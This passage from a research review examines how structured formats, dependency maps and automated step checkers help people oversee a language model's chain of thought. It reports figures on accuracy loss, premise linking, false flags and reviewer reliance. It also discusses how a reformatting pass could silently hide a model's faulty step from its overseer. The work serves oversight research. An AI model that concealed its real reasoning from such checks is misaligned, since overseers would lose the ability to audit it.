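Fan's claim that strong models are unaffected is less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first scored 93% with the long format, but only 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider ran the model, since its other scores stayed the same. Even so, an organisation that relies on such a format should keep testing it. Fan also cites a 2026 analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found that format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, so large losses may be uncommon.

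None of these experiments tested a competing-hypotheses matrix or a dependency map. Fan's long format is the closest, because it has many parts that the model must fill in while solving the problem. Schröppel's tagged and cross-referenced steps were about as accurate as a plain chain of thought, but the test was on arithmetic. A matrix may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on questions that are easy for the model and much more on hard ones. Unfortunately, hard questions are also where displayed reasoning is most likely to be faithful, because the model needs it to reach the answer.

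A correctly completed format is also weak evidence of a correct answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the dangerous case "wrong answer, valid schema". Verma measured how often this happens when a model must choose a software function and fill in its inputs. Enforcing the format raised the share of Qwen3-8B's requests in valid form from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 52% to 57.5%. Two other models already wrote every request in valid form, but only about 55% of their requests were correct.

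### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

One way to avoid the loss is to let the model reason in ordinary text, then put the result into the required format in a second pass. Lee and colleagues compared this with doing both at once in 72 combinations of model, task and format. Adding the second pass clearly improved accuracy in 42 and clearly reduced it in two, but used roughly twice as much text. In Fan's test, the second pass recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single-pass version, in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger word and software enforces the format from then on.

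The drawback is that a matrix written this way comes after the answer by design, so it can't have influenced the conclusion. At best, it accurately summarizes the reasoning that did.

In the checkout example, the model's chain of thought cited the failed card payments only as a reason to blame the new version. If the model then had to fill in every cell in a second pass, it would also have to rate how well those failures fit a fault at the payment company, a possibility it had never considered. It might correctly write "fits". That cell would help an owner check the argument, but it would mislead an owner who wanted to know how the model had reached its answer.

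A second pass could also hide a mistake by correcting it. If the free reasoning reached the right answer through a bad step, the formatted version might replace that step with a good one, and the overseer would never see the mistake. Tam and colleagues found that converting free text into a format also occasionally added errors to Llama 3 8B's answers.

Researchers could measure these changes by adding unusual steps, some sound and some unsound, to a chain of thought and counting how many remain unchanged after the conversion. Lee and colleagues, like Fan, measured whether the final answers were right, which can't show whether the conversion silently corrected a faulty step. Until then, an organisation can keep the original text next to the matrix, link each cell to its source passage, and mark any cell without one as an addition. Those links would also need checking, since software that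 extracts maps from text makes errors.

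## Do dependency maps help automated checkers and the people who use them?

Software can use a dependency map to check an argument as well as display it, taking one step at a time and looking only at what is relevant to that step. An overseer could then concentrate on the steps the software flags, provided the map and the flags are right.

### Checking each step against its own premises

The usual procedure has four stages:

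1. Split the reasoning into steps.
2. For each step, find its premises, meaning the earlier steps it directly relies on.
3. Check the step against those premises alone.
4. Follow the links forward from each faulty step and mark everything that depends on it.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which a model calculates the years between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model dates the launch to 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025 to get 33. The telescope was launched in 1990, so the right answer is 35.

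The launch year is a false premise. Nothing else in the reasoning contradicts it, so a checker can find the error only by looking up the year. The subtraction is valid. If the model had written 43, that would have been an invalid step, which a checker could find without knowing anything about telescopes. The answer of 33 years is an inherited error because it follows correctly from a false premise.

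Some checkers stop at the first mistake and discard the rest. A worked example in *Graph of Verification* (2025) shows what they can miss. Somebody starts in 1st place, falls back five places, moves ahead two, falls behind three and jumps ahead one. The solution gives the positions as 6th, 8th, 11th and 12th. Moving ahead two places from 6th leads to 4th, so "8th" is a mistake. "11th" is three places behind 8th, so it is wrong only because of the earlier mistake. But jumping ahead one place from 11th leads to 10th, so "12th" is a new mistake. Correcting only the first mistake would still give the wrong answer.

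### What premise links added in mathematics

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) tested the procedure on mathematical solutions. They call a chain of thought with premise links a PARC. By their definition, a step's premises must be enough to verify it, and removing any one of them must make it unverifiable.

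Researchers tested two ways of finding a step's premises. The first was to show a model the solution so far and ask it to list all the premises of the next step. The second was to ask about each earlier step separately, which takes many more questions in a long solution. With the second method, GPT-4o named too many premises. On correct solutions to school arithmetic problems, it missed fewer premises than with the first method, but the share of its links that were right fell from 89% to 75%. Models often linked a step to the premises of its premises.

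With the first method, GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of the true premises across four sets of problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98%, and GPT-4o-mini found only 69% to 86%. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference answers. When the researchers checked 71 of these by hand, they disagreed with the premises in four and the error judgments in five. A model with an independent 90% chance of finding each link would find all the links in a ten-link map only 35% of the time.

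The researchers then had seven models label each step as correct, faulty or inheriting an error. Checking against the premises was more accurate than checking against the full text in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and problem set. In those 27, accuracy rose by 2 to 17 percentage points, though the paper's summary gives 6 to 16. The table shows how often GPT-4o labelled steps correctly in competition mathematics.

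| Type of solution | Full text | Premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 51% | 70% |
| Planted error | 68% | 77% |
| Right answer | 99% | 92% |

The last row matters most when few answers are wrong. In solutions with the right answer, GPT-4o mislabelled about 1.4% of steps when given the full text and 8.2% when given the premises. If those mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in a ten-step solution would rise from 13% to 57%. Mistakes probably cluster, so the real increase would be smaller. On school arithmetic, GPT-4o labelled correct solutions slightly more accurately with the premises, so the effect varies with the type of problem.

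The planted errors were also easier to find than the models' own errors. This is a reason for caution about studies that tested people on planted errors, such as the interactive-graph experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

Much of the gain came from labelling inherited errors. In wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o's accuracy on these rose from 13% to 45%, while its accuracy on original errors rose only from 48% to 55%. An overseer mainly needs to find the original error, because marking its consequences is then routine. Llama 3.1 70B did gain more on original errors, from 61% to 75%. But the premise method also used separate questions about arithmetic and logic, while the full-text method required only one label, so some of the improvement may come from the extra questions.

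Better maps would have added little here. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave three of the larger models the reference premises instead of the models' own, accuracy improved by at most about 3.5 points. For short mathematical solutions, judging whether steps were correct was harder than linking them to their premises.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) handles inherited errors by removing doubtful claims before they can support later ones. A model estimates how strongly the accepted claims support the next one. If the estimate is 0.8, the software keeps that claim as a premise in about 80% of repeated runs. It then averages the scores of later claims over all the runs.

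On artificial chains of up to 50 steps, this method scored at least 0.89 on a scale that reflects both missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On a set of more natural chains, it scored 0.71, while checking each claim against all the earlier ones scored 0.70. You et al. attribute the small difference to natural chains containing few inherited errors, or at least few labelled ones. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of runs, so it doesn't protect against a model that misjudges the support every time.

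### When the map is wrong

A map that omits a premise can both hide an error and cause a false alarm. Suppose the Hubble map lacked the link from the launch year to the subtraction. A fact-checker could still flag the year, but the answer of 33 would look unaffected. A strict logic checker might also flag the valid subtraction, because the map would show no source for 1992. An extra link would cast doubt on a correct claim by marking it as dependent on the false year.

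*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* measured mistakes in dependency maps on questions that require two to four linked facts. When the researchers supplied the steps and their answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 drew the links almost perfectly. When the models also had to produce the steps, they recovered 89% and 81% of the true links, respectively. Accuracy fell as questions got longer. Claude recovered 92% of the links on two-step questions and 81% on four-step ones, while Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 78% to 34%. Newer models may do better, and these scores may understate accuracy because some questions have more than one valid map. But reasoning models often write chains of a hundred steps, far longer than those tested.

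The same study tested what happens when software calculates an answer from a faulty map, using 446 questions for which Llama's links differed from the reference. The software's answers scored 0.66 for overlap with the right answer when it used the reference links and 0.60 when it used Llama's. All 446 of Llama's maps were well formed, with no loops and a path from every step to the answer, so a format check would have passed them.

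A correct map did help locate errors. The software had a model answer each subquestion repeatedly and treated disagreement among the answers as a sign of low confidence. When the final answer was wrong, the intermediate step with the lowest confidence was the first wrong one 70% of the time. However, there were so few steps that guessing would often have found it too.

### Checking facts and logic in long chains

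Chen and colleagues designed ReasonDiag, a tool for long chains of thought that combines a dependency map with checks of facts and logic. GPT-5 splits the chain into sentences, sets aside those that make no checkable claim, and uses the PARC method to find the premises of the rest. To check facts, the tool searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. To check logic, GPT-5 translates a step and its premises into formulas, and a solver program tests whether the step follows from the premises.

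In the Hubble example, the fact-checker should catch the wrong year and the solver should pass the subtraction. The display uses a green circle and a red outline to mark a step that looks correct but depends on an error. Clicking a flagged step shows the evidence or premises behind the flag.

ReasonDiag's designers chose to flag too much rather than too little. It reports a factual error if its web search finds conflicting evidence or none, and a logical error for any small leap or unstated assumption. They tested it on 13 chains with 1,171 checkable sentences, which people had labelled. The table gives averages over the 13 chains for ReasonDiag and for asking GPT-5 whether each sentence contained an error.

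| | Errors flagged | Flags that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80% | 31% |
| GPT-5 alone | 66% | 43% |

At those rates, ReasonDiag would catch eight errors in a chain with ten and raise about 18 false flags. GPT-5 alone would catch about seven and raise about nine false flags. Every chain in the test contained errors, so the results don't show how many flags either would raise on a fully correct chain.

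About 44% of ReasonDiag's false flags were inherited. In one chain, the web search found a claim similar but not equivalent to a correct statement about triangular numbers, and the fact-checker treated it as a refutation. That mistake led to a run of 18 flagged sentences. Chen and colleagues argue that a user can trace such a run to its source and dismiss it all at once. If users always did this, a rough calculation suggests that 44% of the remaining flags would be justified. That is about the same share as for GPT-5 alone, and ReasonDiag would catch more errors. Nobody has measured how often users would succeed.

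Sixteen people then tried the tool in sessions of about 50 minutes. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps and 6.0 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. A mathematics student followed the red links back from a wrong answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing it. Another participant traced a baseball statistic to a sentence in which the model had expressed uncertainty about it. Later steps treated the figure as settled, a change that is easy to miss in ordinary text.

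These sessions show that people could use the map and liked it. They don't show whether it improved error detection, because the researchers reported no accuracy scores and had no comparison group. They also couldn't measure false alarms, because both examples contained errors and the tasks included finding where the error was and why it happened. Participants found the map hard to read when many links crossed, and one said that finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

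### Claims that a solver can't settle

A solver gives exact answers about formulas, but someone must first translate ordinary language into formulas. In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do this for three sets of questions. A reasoning step fails if the model can't translate it, if it contradicts earlier steps, or if no acceptable premise supports it. The last row below is a new calculation from the published figures.

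| | Logic puzzles | Biomedical questions | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed every check | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Right answers among chains that passed | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| Right answers among chains that failed | 61% | 80% | 79% |

On the logic puzzles, passing the check was a useful sign that the answer was right. On biomedical and tax questions, most chains failed the check, and about four in five of those still reached the right answer. Some may have reached it through bad reasoning, in which case the flag was justified. But an overseer deciding whether to accept the answer would have learned little from the flag.

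How a model writes also affects what a solver can verify. In *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5-nano both solved at least 99% of a set of artificial logic problems, but the solver failed to verify 64% of Gemini's steps and only 11% of GPT-5-nano's. Hu and colleagues also let models rewrite the steps that failed. On another set of problems, this cut Gemini's unverified steps from 76% to 28%, while its share of right answers slipped from 79% to 78%. Making steps easier to verify may be worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee better answers.

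The translation can also be wrong. *SymDiag* (2026) describes a system that translates each step in two ways and flags the step if the results conflict. When a step doesn't follow, the system can produce a counterexample, a case in which the premises hold but the step is false. A person can check this case without reading the formulas.

Unstated premises are a harder problem. Feng and colleagues have the model supply any premise that a step needs, from the source documents or from common sense. On the tax questions, a second model judged about 16% of the common-sense premises unacceptable. In the checkout example, a solver would reject the step that clears the payment company. If the software then added the missing premise, that a fault at the company would have affected both shops, the solver would accept the step whether or not the premise was true. The overseer could catch a false premise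 only by reading what the software had added.

### Letting a person accept each link

GroundWork, the system that combines a map with a competing-hypotheses matrix, leaves more of these decisions to the user. A model first extracts claims, evidence and objections from a set of documents, and a second pass checks the warrants and the source passages. The extracted map stays fixed, and the user builds a separate working argument by copying parts of the map, adding new parts, and accepting or rejecting the model's proposals.

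To build the matrix, the model rates each item as supporting, attacking or neutral towards each claim, and the rows that best separate the claims come first. In one of the designers' scenarios, an analyst is weighing whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The matrix shows that most of the evidence fits both answers, so the analyst lists events to watch for instead of choosing one. In another, a lawyer sets aside one investigator's report, and half the support for a claim disappears. In both, the map reveals that an argument is weaker than it looks. However, the active view leaves out neutral items, so a wrong "neutral" rating could hide important evidence.

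Vink and colleagues also showed GroundWork to four experts, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, in guided sessions of about an hour. The experts recognised the parts of an argument from their own work, but pointed out that the number of supporting items shows little about how much each should matter. For the lawyer, one Supreme Court ruling outweighs several from lower courts. The immunologist always goes back to the original paper. The consultant worried about losing the understanding that comes from organising documents by hand. Organising by hand also seems to be where students gain most from argument maps.

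The study didn't count errors or compare GroundWork with another tool, so it doesn't show whether GroundWork helps people catch more errors. Vink and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a coherent structure isn't evidence of sound reasoning. Requiring a person to accept each link keeps bad links out of the argument only if that person notices them. Someone reviewing fifty proposed links may start to approve them by habit, and no one has tested how many wrong links users accept.

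### Do flags replace the reader's judgement?

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same map of an AI model's reasoning with and without automated flags. The closest is the small geometry study described earlier, but its software added the arrows and the flags at the same time.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people stated how likely an answer was before and after consulting a language model. They moved towards the model's guess, though less when it was wrong, and there was no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the model alone. If people treat a checker's flags in the same way, an overseer may add little to the checker. The absence of a flag could also mislead people, much as the ticks in the display for web agents repeated the agent's mistakes.

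Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader finds 60% of the errors in a long chain unaided. A checker then flags 80% of the errors, as ReasonDiag did, and the reader recognises 70% of the flagged errors as real. The reader has then caught 56% of all the errors through the flags, so whether the checker helps depends on how many more they find in the steps without flags.

| What the reader does with unflagged steps | Errors found |
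|---|---|
| Reads them as carefully as before | 68% |
| Skips them | 56% |

The flags help the first reader and harm the second, although the checker is equally good in both cases. The second reader does save time, which they could use on other answers. To find out which pattern is more common, researchers would need to run studies that include errors the checker missed and correct chains it wrongly flagged, and record which steps people read.
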